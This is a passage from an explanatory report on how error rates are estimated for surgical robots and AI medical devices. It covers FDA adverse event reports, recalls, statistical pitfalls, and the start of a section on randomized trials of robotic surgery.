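# Error rates and human oversight of automated, robot-assisted and AI systems in high-consequence decisions

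## What counts as an error, and how error rates are estimated

Automated and robot-assisted systems take part in many decisions and procedures in which a mistake can injure people or deprive them of liberty or income. Surgeons operate through robotic arms, doctors read scans that software has already marked, cars steer themselves, and courts and benefit offices use computed scores. In most of these settings, someone has the job of watching the system and correcting, overruling or stopping it, which is called human oversight. Researchers estimate how reliable the systems are, and how much oversight helps, by counting injuries, missed diagnoses, crashes or wrong decisions and dividing each count by the number of occasions on which that error or harm could have happened.

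Such counts are easy to misread, because a broken instrument may harm nobody and a patient may die even though no part of the machine failed. The error rate for one kind of system may also be a poor guide to another's, because the division of labor between person and machine differs.

### Who decides and who acts

In robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon at a console controls every movement of the robotic instruments. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, the dominant surgical robot of the past two decades, works this way, so a bad cut is ordinarily the surgeon's error unless the robotic arm failed to follow the surgeon's hand movements. Decision-support software gives a person a finding, risk score or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. The software can be wrong, and the person can err by following it when it is wrong or dismissing it when it is right. Automation that acts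 alone, such as a self-driving car, selects and carries out actions, and its mistakes take effect unless someone intervenes in time.

A complication rate from robot-assisted surgery therefore reflects the combined effects of surgeons, patients and instruments, and doesn't show whether a program can recognize a tumor.

Engineers describe the range between these arrangements by level of autonomy, or how much of a task the machine does without human direction. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale for medical robots modeled on the one for cars. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a five-level version to the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance records for 2015 to 2023.

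| Level | Who does what | Robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates a plan for the individual patient; the surgeon approves it and watches | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
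| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 | none |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation, with no human needed | 0 | none |

The level numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which scale they come from. Yang and colleagues put robots that only follow the surgeon's commands at Level 0, which the later version lacks. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, also puts most robotic surgery at level 1 but puts bone milling at level 4, because the robot removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has validated the plan. The level does not measure danger either, since risk depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues concede.

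Their review also found that manufacturers had reported machine-learning functions to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, and those functions covered such things as camera control and measurement. Surgical robots and AI are therefore mostly separate subjects so far. Clinical test data accompanied only 19 of the 49, so for most of these machines any error rate has to come from their use on patients after clearance.

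### Errors, complications, malfunctions and adverse events

An error is something a person did wrong or failed to do. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer funded by the US government's health-care quality agency, counts acts and omissions as errors even if they harmed nobody but easily could have. An event is a near miss if only luck or early detection prevented injury, such as when a nurse gives a patient's pills to the other man in the room, who notices that they are not his. Most errors cause no injury, according to Florida State University's *Patient Safety Definitions*.

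A complication is an unwanted medical result of treatment, whether or not anyone made a mistake. *Classification of Surgical Complications* (Dindo, Demartines and Clavien, 2004) defines it as any deviation from the normal course after an operation and grades it by the treatment it requires. Grade I requires little or no treatment, grade IIIb requires a procedure under general anesthesia, and grade V is death. The definition excludes sequelae, which are inherent in the operation, such as the inability to walk after a leg amputation. It also excludes failures to cure, in which the operation goes smoothly but does not achieve its purpose, as when some of the tumor remains.

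*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended.

In hospital research, an "adverse event" is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the disease. Device regulators use the term more broadly. Under the US rule, a manufacturer must report any death or serious injury to which its device may have contributed, including through user error. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. An adverse event report therefore need not involve both a malfunction and an injury, and it does not establish what caused the event.

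A series of 132 prostate removals in Rome illustrates the difference between these categories. Totaro, Scarciglia and colleagues (2024) described the operations, performed with Medtronic's surgeon-controlled robot Hugo, in *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo™ RAS*. They counted 17 system errors, in which an arm jammed or stopped responding to the console, along with nine broken instruments and eight significant conflicts between arms. About a quarter of the operations had at least one such problem. These operations did not take significantly longer on average, although a restart of the entire system extended one of them to 374 minutes, against a mean of 242. The surgeons recorded no significant complication during any operation. One patient did need a second abdominal operation for a perforated bowel, but that injury occurred while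 the surgeons were freeing adhesions from earlier stomach surgery. It was classed as a grade IIIb complication, but the grade does not indicate whether a careful surgeon would have avoided the injury, which determines whether it was also an error.

In the least favorable result in the series, pathologists found cancer at the cut edge in 54 of the 132 specimens (40.9%), compared with 26% to 32% in earlier studies. This result fits none of the four terms. Dindo and colleagues define tumor left behind as a failure to cure, so it appears in no complication table. Totaro and colleagues blamed the lack of an instrument for gentle grasping, which would be a design limitation in a machine that was working as specified. Their explanation remains a conjecture because they had no control group and their rate of clinically significant positive edges, 28%, was in line with other reports.

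An error count also depends on the period it covers. *Comparison of short-term surgical outcomes using da Vinci S, Si and Xi* lists three stomach-cancer operations that surgeons began with the robot and finished without it. Two were because of machine trouble, and the third was because of an injury to the portal vein, the large vein that feeds the liver. That patient lost about two and a half liters of blood in an operation that lasted nearly ten hours. The paper lists "none" under postoperative complications for all three patients, so a reader who looked only at that column would miss both the malfunctions and the bleeding.

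Human and organizational errors can also cause harm when a robot does not break down. Stephen Pettitt died after robot-assisted heart valve surgery in Newcastle, England, in 2015. According to BBC News' *Newcastle robot surgery inquest*, the surgeon had had no one-to-one training on the da Vinci robot, and two expert advisers left during the operation.

In *Safety of inpatient care in surgical settings* (2024), nurses and physicians reviewed the records of 1,009 surgical patients at 11 US hospitals and found 593 adverse events. They judged 59.5% of these at least possibly preventable, but only 20.7% definitely or probably so. Counting every harm as an error would therefore overstate errors by a factor of about 1.7 under the looser standard and nearly 5 under the stricter one. Even trained reviewers usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event occurred at all, as AHRQ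 PSNet notes, and more events are considered preventable as medicine learns how to prevent them. Definitions of a single complication can also vary widely. Dindo and colleagues cite a review that found 56 definitions of a leaking bowel join in 97 publications.

### Misses and false alarms

For software that sorts people into those who have a condition and those who do not, errors are easier to define, provided that somebody later establishes the truth. A false negative is a real case that the system misses, and a false positive is an alarm where there is no case. Four proportions describe the performance:

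- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real.
- Negative predictive value is the share of all-clears that are correct.

Suppose a clinic runs a program with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 people, 0.5% of whom have the disease. The program finds 45 of the 50 sick people and raises an alarm for 5% of the 9,950 healthy people.

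| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | about 498 | about 543 |
| No alarm | 5 | about 9,452 | about 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 45 divided by 543, or about 8%. There are about eleven false alarms for every real one, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90% or better, because the disease is rare. If 10% of the 10,000 people had it, the same program would produce 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two in three alarms would be real. Sensitivity and specificity measured in hospital patients are therefore not enough to predict what share of a screening program's alarms will be false, and both may change in a different group of patients.

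Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The program is right about 95% of the time, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.5% of the time and miss every case. Most systems also have an adjustable threshold, and lowering it catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, which is not a statistical question.

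### Why a rate needs a denominator and a comparison

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of decisions or procedures in which they could have occurred. The same errors can give different rates depending on the denominator. For example, the 498 false alarms above affected 5% of the healthy people and made up 92% of the alarms.

Reports of adverse events can increase simply because a system is used more, so estimating an error rate requires a denominator, such as the number of procedures. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found that yearly reports to the FDA about surgical robots rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the yearly number of robotic procedures rose tenfold. Much of the growth was in malfunction reports. The rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly level from 2007 on, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.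 Because hospitals and companies do not report everything, the paper treats its rates as lower bounds.

Even a well-estimated rate is hard to judge without a comparison. Whether 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures is a good record depends on how safe the alternatives would have been for the same patients. Alemzadeh and colleagues state that their data cannot show how robotic and non-robotic surgery compare. Judging any system requires knowing what would have happened to the same people without it, which nobody observes directly.

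### What small numbers can show

New systems often come with a record of no failures at all. How much such a record proves depends on its length. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

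*Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, a 2026 report from a British neurosurgical center, describes 49 robot-assisted cases in which surgeons found no misplaced screw that needed revision. The formula gives an upper limit of 5.9%, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to one revision in every 17 patients. The center would need about 1,500 cases without a revision to lower the limit to 0.2%. The uncertainty is still large when one failure has occurred. The center had one system malfunction in 48 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 10.9%.

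The bound applies only to the type of failure that researchers checked for. The British surgeons reviewed routine images but did not grade the position of each screw, and they warn that their zero is a revision rate, not a measure of accuracy. The formula also assumes that every case carries the same risk. In Rome, eight of the Hugo robot's 17 system errors occurred in the first nine operations, before a major software update, so a rate over all 132 operations combines results from two versions of the machine.

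Telling two rates apart takes far more cases than bounding one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of two treatments, with n patients in each group. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates, which is its typical chance fluctuation, is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. By the usual convention a trial should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, in a two-sided test that gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is none. For that the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

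n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

*Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) found serious bile duct injury after 0.2% of conventional keyhole gallbladder removals and 0.7% of robot-assisted ones. For these rates, the sum in the brackets is about 0.00895 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 2,800 patients per group. To tell 0.2% from 0.25%, a trial would need about 141,000 per group. The difference is ten times smaller, which multiplies n by a hundred, but the variance is smaller at 0.25% than at 0.7%, which roughly halves n.

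A trial with a few hundred patients can therefore provide some information about common complications but almost none about rare catastrophic ones. Such a trial would probably report "no significant difference" even if one treatment caused the rare injury three times as often as the other. Small numbers of cases also limit studies of decision support. In the screening example, only 50 of the 10,000 people are real cases, and detecting 45 of them is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

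### When the patients differ

Large databases solve the problem of small samples but introduce selection bias. Doctors choose who gets which treatment, and if that choice is related to the patient's risk, differences in outcome partly reflect differences between the patients. The direction of the bias is not always obvious. Kalata and colleagues point out that surgeons learning to use a robot may start with easy cases, which would make its results look better, or save it for difficult ones, which would make them look worse. The Rome team started with easier cases, excluding patients with earlier major abdominal surgery or pelvic radiotherapy from its first ten operations with Hugo.

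Randomly assigning treatments ensures that the groups differ only by chance, in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. It does not remove the imprecision of small samples, and the results apply most reliably to surgeons and patients like those who took part.

Risk adjustment uses data from ordinary practice. A statistical model estimates how the outcome varies with each recorded characteristic, then compares the treatments as if those characteristics were equal. Kalata and colleagues had the records of about a million Medicare patients, of whom some 25,000 had robot-assisted surgery. The robotic group had slightly more chronic illness, but its operations were more than twice as likely to be planned in advance (34% against 15%). After adjustment for age, sex, race and ethnicity, 29 accompanying conditions, diagnosis and year, the risk of bile duct injury was 3.16 times as high with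 the robot. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* tested more directly whether difficult patients explain the gap, by sorting patients into risk groups. The ratio was 3.14 in the low-risk group, so a concentration of patients whose records show high risk does not explain it. Neither analysis can correct for anything missing from the records, such as how inflamed the gallbladder looked to the surgeon.

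An instrumental variable is used to adjust for unrecorded differences between patients. It influences which treatment patients get but affects the outcome in no other way, so it works somewhat like random assignment. Kalata and colleagues used the share of gallbladder removals that surgeons in the patient's hospital region had done robotically the year before. Patients in regions with a higher share are more likely to have robotic surgery, whatever the state of their gallbladder. The researchers first predicted each patient's odds of robotic surgery from the regional share and the recorded characteristics. They then added the part of the actual choice that this model failed to predict, which would reflect the surgeon's unrecorded reasons, as a variable in the model of injuries. The relative risk fell to 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.63.

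The drop from 3.16 to 1.88 may partly reflect the removal of bias, but the two figures also describe different people, because the instrumental estimate applies to patients who could reasonably have had either operation. That estimate also assumes that regions quick to buy robots were the same as other regions in every other respect that affects bile ducts, including the skill of their surgeons. The regional share strongly predicted who had robotic surgery, but data can only make this assumption plausible, not prove it.

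## Malfunctions, injuries and recalls reported for surgical robots and AI devices

The Medicare records used in the gallbladder comparison covered every operation, including those that went well. For many surgical robots and most AI devices, the main public evidence is limited to recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product already in use, and reports to the FDA about particular incidents.

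### How a report reaches the FDA

The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. If a robotic instrument breaks during an operation, the hospital typically tells the manufacturer, which investigates, decides whether the law requires a report and, if so, files one. Importers and certain health facilities must also report, while clinicians and patients may do so voluntarily, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. Manufacturers must report within 30 days of learning of an event, or within five working days for certain high-risk events. They submit more than 95% of the reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

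Manufacturers therefore write most of the record. Each report has fields for the device, the maker, the dates and the type of event (death, injury, malfunction or other), plus a free-text description and the manufacturer's comments. Reports often misclassify patient deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive, and Alemzadeh and colleagues found 160 reports on surgical robots that described an injury but were labeled "malfunction" or "other."

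A report can show that a kind of failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened. In one robotic chest operation that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, an electronic component failed and the robot entered an unrecoverable error state. The surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of switching to a conventional technique. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide pumped in to make room for the instruments escaped, and the patient was injured. The team had also been inadequately trained for such faults, so describing the event as only a machine failure or only a human error would be incomplete.

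MAUDE cannot show how often such things happen. Kirchner, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, point out that one surgical team may consider an unplanned reboot of the robot worth reporting and another may not. The number of reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = procedures × events per procedure × share of events reported

The database shows only the number of reports. If reports double, the device may have become more dangerous, hospitals may be using it twice as much, or people may be reporting problems more diligently.

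### Late reports and reports that cover many events

The date a report arrives can also mislead, because manufacturers file some reports late. Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis led a study of these delays in *The BMJ*. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for over half of the late reports. One company, Becton Dickinson, had found the events it reported by reviewing 2 million service records dating back to 2018, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). The company said none of its reports had come from customer complaints.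 A plot of reports by date of receipt would have shown a jump even though the devices had not changed.

A single report to the FDA can cover many events. For decades, the agency's alternative summary reporting program let selected manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. Companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, and over a million reports from about 15 years were kept in a database that only the FDA could access. The agency ended that program in 2019. It still lets makers of many low-risk devices summarize some malfunctions each quarter under a public program, according to Medtech Insight's *Final Guidance Details FDA’s Summary Reporting Program*.

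A study published in *The BMJ* in November 2026 found that the FDA had also continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public, and that manufacturers have increasingly relied on the practice. According to Kenner's (2026) account of the study, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, the company described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use in 57% of the summary reports, and chose "insufficient information" as the device problem in 38%. In 11%, it wrongly indicated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

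These figures cover medical devices in general, so they don't measure how many events are missing for any particular robot or AI product. But because events are missing, counting database entries is an unreliable way to compare two devices if only one manufacturer has an exemption. In their study of spine robots, Kirchner and colleagues checked the files from the old summary program for events involving these robots and found none.

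### Surgical robots from 2000 to 2013

MAUDE does not record the total number of procedures performed, so Alemzadeh and colleagues took it from the manufacturer's annual reports and investor presentations. They wrote a program that searched 2.9 million records for surgical robots and extracted details from the free text, and they reviewed its results by hand. The program found 10,624 reports for 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, and the other 1,028 had a different event type or none.

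There were about six reports and somewhat less than one death or injury per 1,000 procedures. Since 2007, deaths and injuries have averaged 83.4 per 100,000 procedures (95% confidence interval 74.2 to 92.7).

Reporting was uneven over time. The FDA received 938 of the 1,391 injury reports and 58 of the 144 death reports in 2013. The rate, which has been level since 2007, is based on the year in which events occurred, so many of the reports received in 2013 must have concerned earlier operations. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and the FDA and the press had raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013.

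The technical problems fell into these groups, with some reports belonging to more than one:

| Problem | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Operations converted to a non-robotic technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing, or damage to the cover of an instrument's tip | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
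| Instruments moving without a command, or not responding | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| Other, such as damaged cables and power supplies | 5,092 | 55 | 1 | 62 |

The failures that stopped operations mostly differed from those that injured people. System errors and video problems made up 7.4% of all reports but 59% of conversions and 82% of postponed operations. A system error occurs when the robot's safety mechanism detects a fault it cannot correct, and the surgeon has to restart the robot or finish without it. Arcing rarely ended a robotic operation, but about one in six arcing reports involved an injury, such as a burn.

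The category that includes uncontrolled movement by surgical robots accounts for 10.1% of the reports, but it also covers instruments that failed to work. The paper's abstract gives 8.6%, which doesn't match the counts.

In 1,104 cases, or 10.4% of the reports, the team interrupted the procedure to restart the system, switch to another surgical method or reschedule. This count understates the disruption because it leaves out most of the time surgeons spent looking for broken pieces inside patients. However, staff found 1,019 of the malfunctions before the operation began.

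Alemzadeh and colleagues also read the death and injury reports filed through 2012 to see what the reporters had blamed:

- Of 86 deaths, reporters attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's history and 6 to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 27 reports gave no usable explanation.
- Of 410 injuries, 254 (62%) involved a device malfunction and 29 a mistake by the surgeon or staff. In 77 cases the cause was missing.

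The 62% figure does not show that malfunctions cause most injuries in robotic surgery. It is that high partly because people are less likely to report a surgeon's mistake to a database of device problems. The review of reports also ended just before the sharp rise in 2013, so it covers less than a third of the injury reports.

From 2007 to 2013, there were 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures in heart, chest, head and neck surgery and 5.7 in gynecology, urology and general surgery, a ratio of 9.2 (confidence interval 6.4 to 13.4). Conversions were about three times as frequent in the first group. Injuries were only 1.27 times as frequent, and the confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.63 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

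The number of procedures in the riskier group is an estimate, because the manufacturer published separate counts only for the three common specialties and the researchers assigned the remainder to the others. An error in this estimate would change the death and injury rates by the same proportion, so it cannot explain why the gap between the groups was so much wider for deaths than for injuries. Sicker patients and more dangerous operations are a likelier explanation than more frequent robot failures in chest surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues point to the complexity of the procedures and surgeons' more limited experience with the robot in these fields.

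The MAUDE counts are too low, but it is uncertain by how much. Hospitals that published their own records had malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations (range 0.4% to 8%), about six times the 0.46% in MAUDE. Earlier studies of robotic surgery had complication rates of 2% or more, compared with 0.08% for patient harm in MAUDE. Underreporting explains only part of this larger gap, because the studies also counted complications unrelated to the device, which nobody has to report to the FDA.

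The data end in 2013, so they reflect the equipment of that time and a period when robotic surgery was growing rapidly and many surgeons were new to it.

### Spine robots from 2017 to 2021

Kirchner and colleagues later analyzed spine robots, which help the surgeon place screws in the vertebrae along a planned path. These robots can therefore do harm without breaking, by directing the surgeon to the wrong place.

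There were 265 events in 263 reports from August 2017 to November 2021. Misplaced screws accounted for 163 of them (61.5%), mechanical failures for 23 and software failures for 18. Twenty-five patients had to return to the operating room because of a misplaced screw. Another 14 patients had a nerve injury, seven had a tear in the membrane around the spinal cord and two had bleeding.

Two models from one manufacturer, the Mazor X and Mazor X Stealth, were involved in 80% of the events. Kirchner and colleagues attributed this to the manufacturer's large market share but did not calculate event rates.

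The 48 misplacements with serious consequences are still informative because such cases are rare in the published studies. In a meta-analysis of randomized trials that the paper cites, only 31 of 1,140 robot-guided screws (2.7%) were poorly positioned. Much of the evidence for the robots' accuracy comes from specialized centers or industry-funded research, and ordinary hospitals may do worse. The reports can't establish that they do without the total number of operations, which is needed to calculate a rate.

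In a further 58 events, the team noticed that the system was imprecise before placing a screw. Teams have less reason to report an error they catch in time, so the true share of the robot's errors that surgeons catch could be much higher than the roughly one quarter in these reports (58 caught, 163 misplaced screws).

### The TruDi navigation system

Bad guidance is also the main complaint about TruDi, a system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head but does not move them. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. According to the company, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

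Reuters investigated problems reported with TruDi after AI was added to it, in an article that also ran in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). TruDi drew seven malfunction reports and one injury report in about three years on the market without AI. After AI was added, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, most of which alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

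Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had sinus surgery in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had surgery in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to the product. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Both cases were ongoing in February 2026, and Reuters could not verify the claims.

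The yearly number of reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years to 100 in four. Under the formula above, the cause could be more harm per operation, more operations or more complete reporting. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Use of new surgical products can grow that much, as it did when robotic procedures increased tenfold between 2006 and 2013. Reporting may also have become more complete, because manufacturers can learn from lawsuits about events they might otherwise never have heard of.

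Usage figures would show whether the rate per operation rose, but not why. The update may have changed other parts of the software, or surgeons may have begun to use the system in harder cases. TruDi already showed the position of instruments before it had any AI, so a wrong position does not by itself implicate the new algorithm. The cause can't be isolated by comparing the two strokes either, because the same surgeon, then a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. Stronger evidence would come from the system's logs, or from measurements of its position error with the old and the new software on the same anatomy.

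The same reasoning applies to the company's defense. The reports don't show whether the AI caused injuries, but an increase this large, with injuries this severe, is a good reason to investigate.

### Reports about other AI devices

Reuters also searched MAUDE for the 1,357 products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which the agency says is incomplete. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

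Neither number is a count of AI errors. Many of the listed products are physical machines with an AI feature, so the 1,401 reports can cover a faulty cable or an overheating part as well as a missed tumor. The 115 may include ordinary software bugs. They may also omit AI errors, because a nurse who sees a wrong reading often can't tell whether an algorithm, a sensor or a loose connection caused it.

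The FDA's standard problem codes have the same weakness, because an error by a diagnostic algorithm could reasonably go under either "Computer Software Problem" or the code for incorrect or imprecise results. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, 10,231 reports on all kinds of devices received from June to October 2026 carried the software code, and the code for incorrect or imprecise results appeared 250,506 times. A further 71,178 reports had the code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem.

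An individual report may not establish whether a device malfunctioned, as two examples from the Tuoi Tre News article show. In June 2025, someone complained to the FDA that Sonio Detect, a program that helps analyze prenatal ultrasound images, was mislabeling fetal structures. The report mentioned no harm, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, says it does not indicate any safety issue. At least 16 other reports claimed that Medtronic's implantable heart monitors, which use AI to sort heart rhythms, had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but declined to explain each one fully. Outsiders cannot use the database to check Medtronic's conclusion, though it may well be right.

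A more basic problem with using MAUDE for diagnostic software is that people probably report a smaller share of false negatives than of mechanical failures. Everyone in the operating room knows when an instrument breaks or a robot stops, but an abnormal heartbeat that a program overlooks comes to light only if someone later makes the diagnosis and goes back to the recording. A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that an AI device is accurate, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) shows how seldom trials provide the missing evidence.

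### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a defect than a report, because the company has acknowledged a problem that needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). The researchers counted each pairing of a recall with a device as one recall event, and found 182 events because many devices had several.

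Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 events, and delayed or lost function caused 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards, which have little to do with AI.

Of the 182 recall events for AI devices, 79 (43.4%) took place within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices that reach the market through the same route, called 510(k). This route lets a manufacturer rely on similarity to an existing product and does not require a prospective test on patients. The comparison concerns the timing of recalls and does not mean that companies recall AI devices twice as often as others.

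The early share is also somewhat inflated, because a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall by November of that year. The study's survival analysis is a better guide because it allows for different lengths of follow-up. It found that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five, so about as many first recalls came in the first year as in the next two combined.

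Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Products of publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too fast. But public companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, which suggests that their products were in much wider use. People have more opportunities to discover a defect in a widely used product, and the model did not adjust for the number of units in service.

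A second analysis, from 2026, followed 903 AI devices from authorization until a recall or the end of August 2024. It found that 43 (4.8%) were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorization. The earlier study found 17 more recalled devices. It covered 47 more devices and three more months, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the two teams probably also matched recalls to products differently.

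The second analysis gives much weaker support to the idea that missing evidence predicts recalls. Devices with no information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard of a recall, meaning the chance of one at any given time, of devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower hazard to one more than three times as high. The estimate for devices with reports of incorrect use was 3.33, with a wider interval of 0.97 to 10.71.

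The two results are compatible. Their intervals overlap between 1.6 and 3.5, and the second study used a statistical method designed to pull uncertain estimates toward no effect. With only 43 recalled devices, the data could do little to offset that pull. Missing validation is plausibly associated with recalls, but the size of the association is poorly known, and neither study can establish that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

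Both counts also predate cuts at the FDA. Former and current employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit that assesses imaging and diagnostic software left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The government says it applies the same standards as before and is recruiting.

### A separate channel for AI errors

Many AI errors would never appear in either FDA database. Hospitals now use programs that write up consultations or answer clinicians' questions, and a mistake that a doctor corrects before it reaches the patient may seem too minor to report. ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, has run a confidential reporting service for device problems since 1972. In 2026 it extended the service to suspected AI errors, including those caught in time. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they find. If they identify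 a safety risk, ECRI alerts hospitals, manufacturers and regulators.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages are shares of respondents, not of AI outputs, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The 35% who were unsure may be the most important result, because knowing about such errors is part of these respondents' jobs.

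The new channel has already received reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). But it shares MAUDE's central weakness, because reporting is voluntary and nobody counts how often the software worked. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced a second project, an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them. This may come closer to an error rate, since it could supply the denominator that incident reports lack. In November, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help build the framework, and its president, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable.

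## Complication rates of robot-assisted surgery in controlled trials

Unlike incident reports, randomized trials have a known number of operations and a comparison group whose patients differ from those in the robotic group only by chance. Most of the large trials concern cancer operations. Some compare robot-assisted surgery with open surgery, which requires a long incision. Others compare it with laparoscopic surgery, the conventional keyhole method, in which the surgeon uses long, straight, hand-held instruments.

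Complications are seldom the main outcome in these trials. Researchers may instead count conversions, in which the surgeon switches from small incisions to open abdominal surgery, or measure how quickly patients recover or how often the cancer returns. They choose the number of patients to suit the main outcome, so the complication rate can remain uncertain even when the main outcome is measured well.

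### Rectal cancer

Surgeons expected the robot's jointed instruments to help in rectal surgery because the rectum lies deep in the pelvis, where straight instruments have little room. Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues (2017) reported the first large test, the ROLARR trial, in *Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion*. Between 2011 and 2014, they randomly assigned 471 patients in ten countries to robotic or laparoscopic surgery. Each of the 40 surgeons used both methods.

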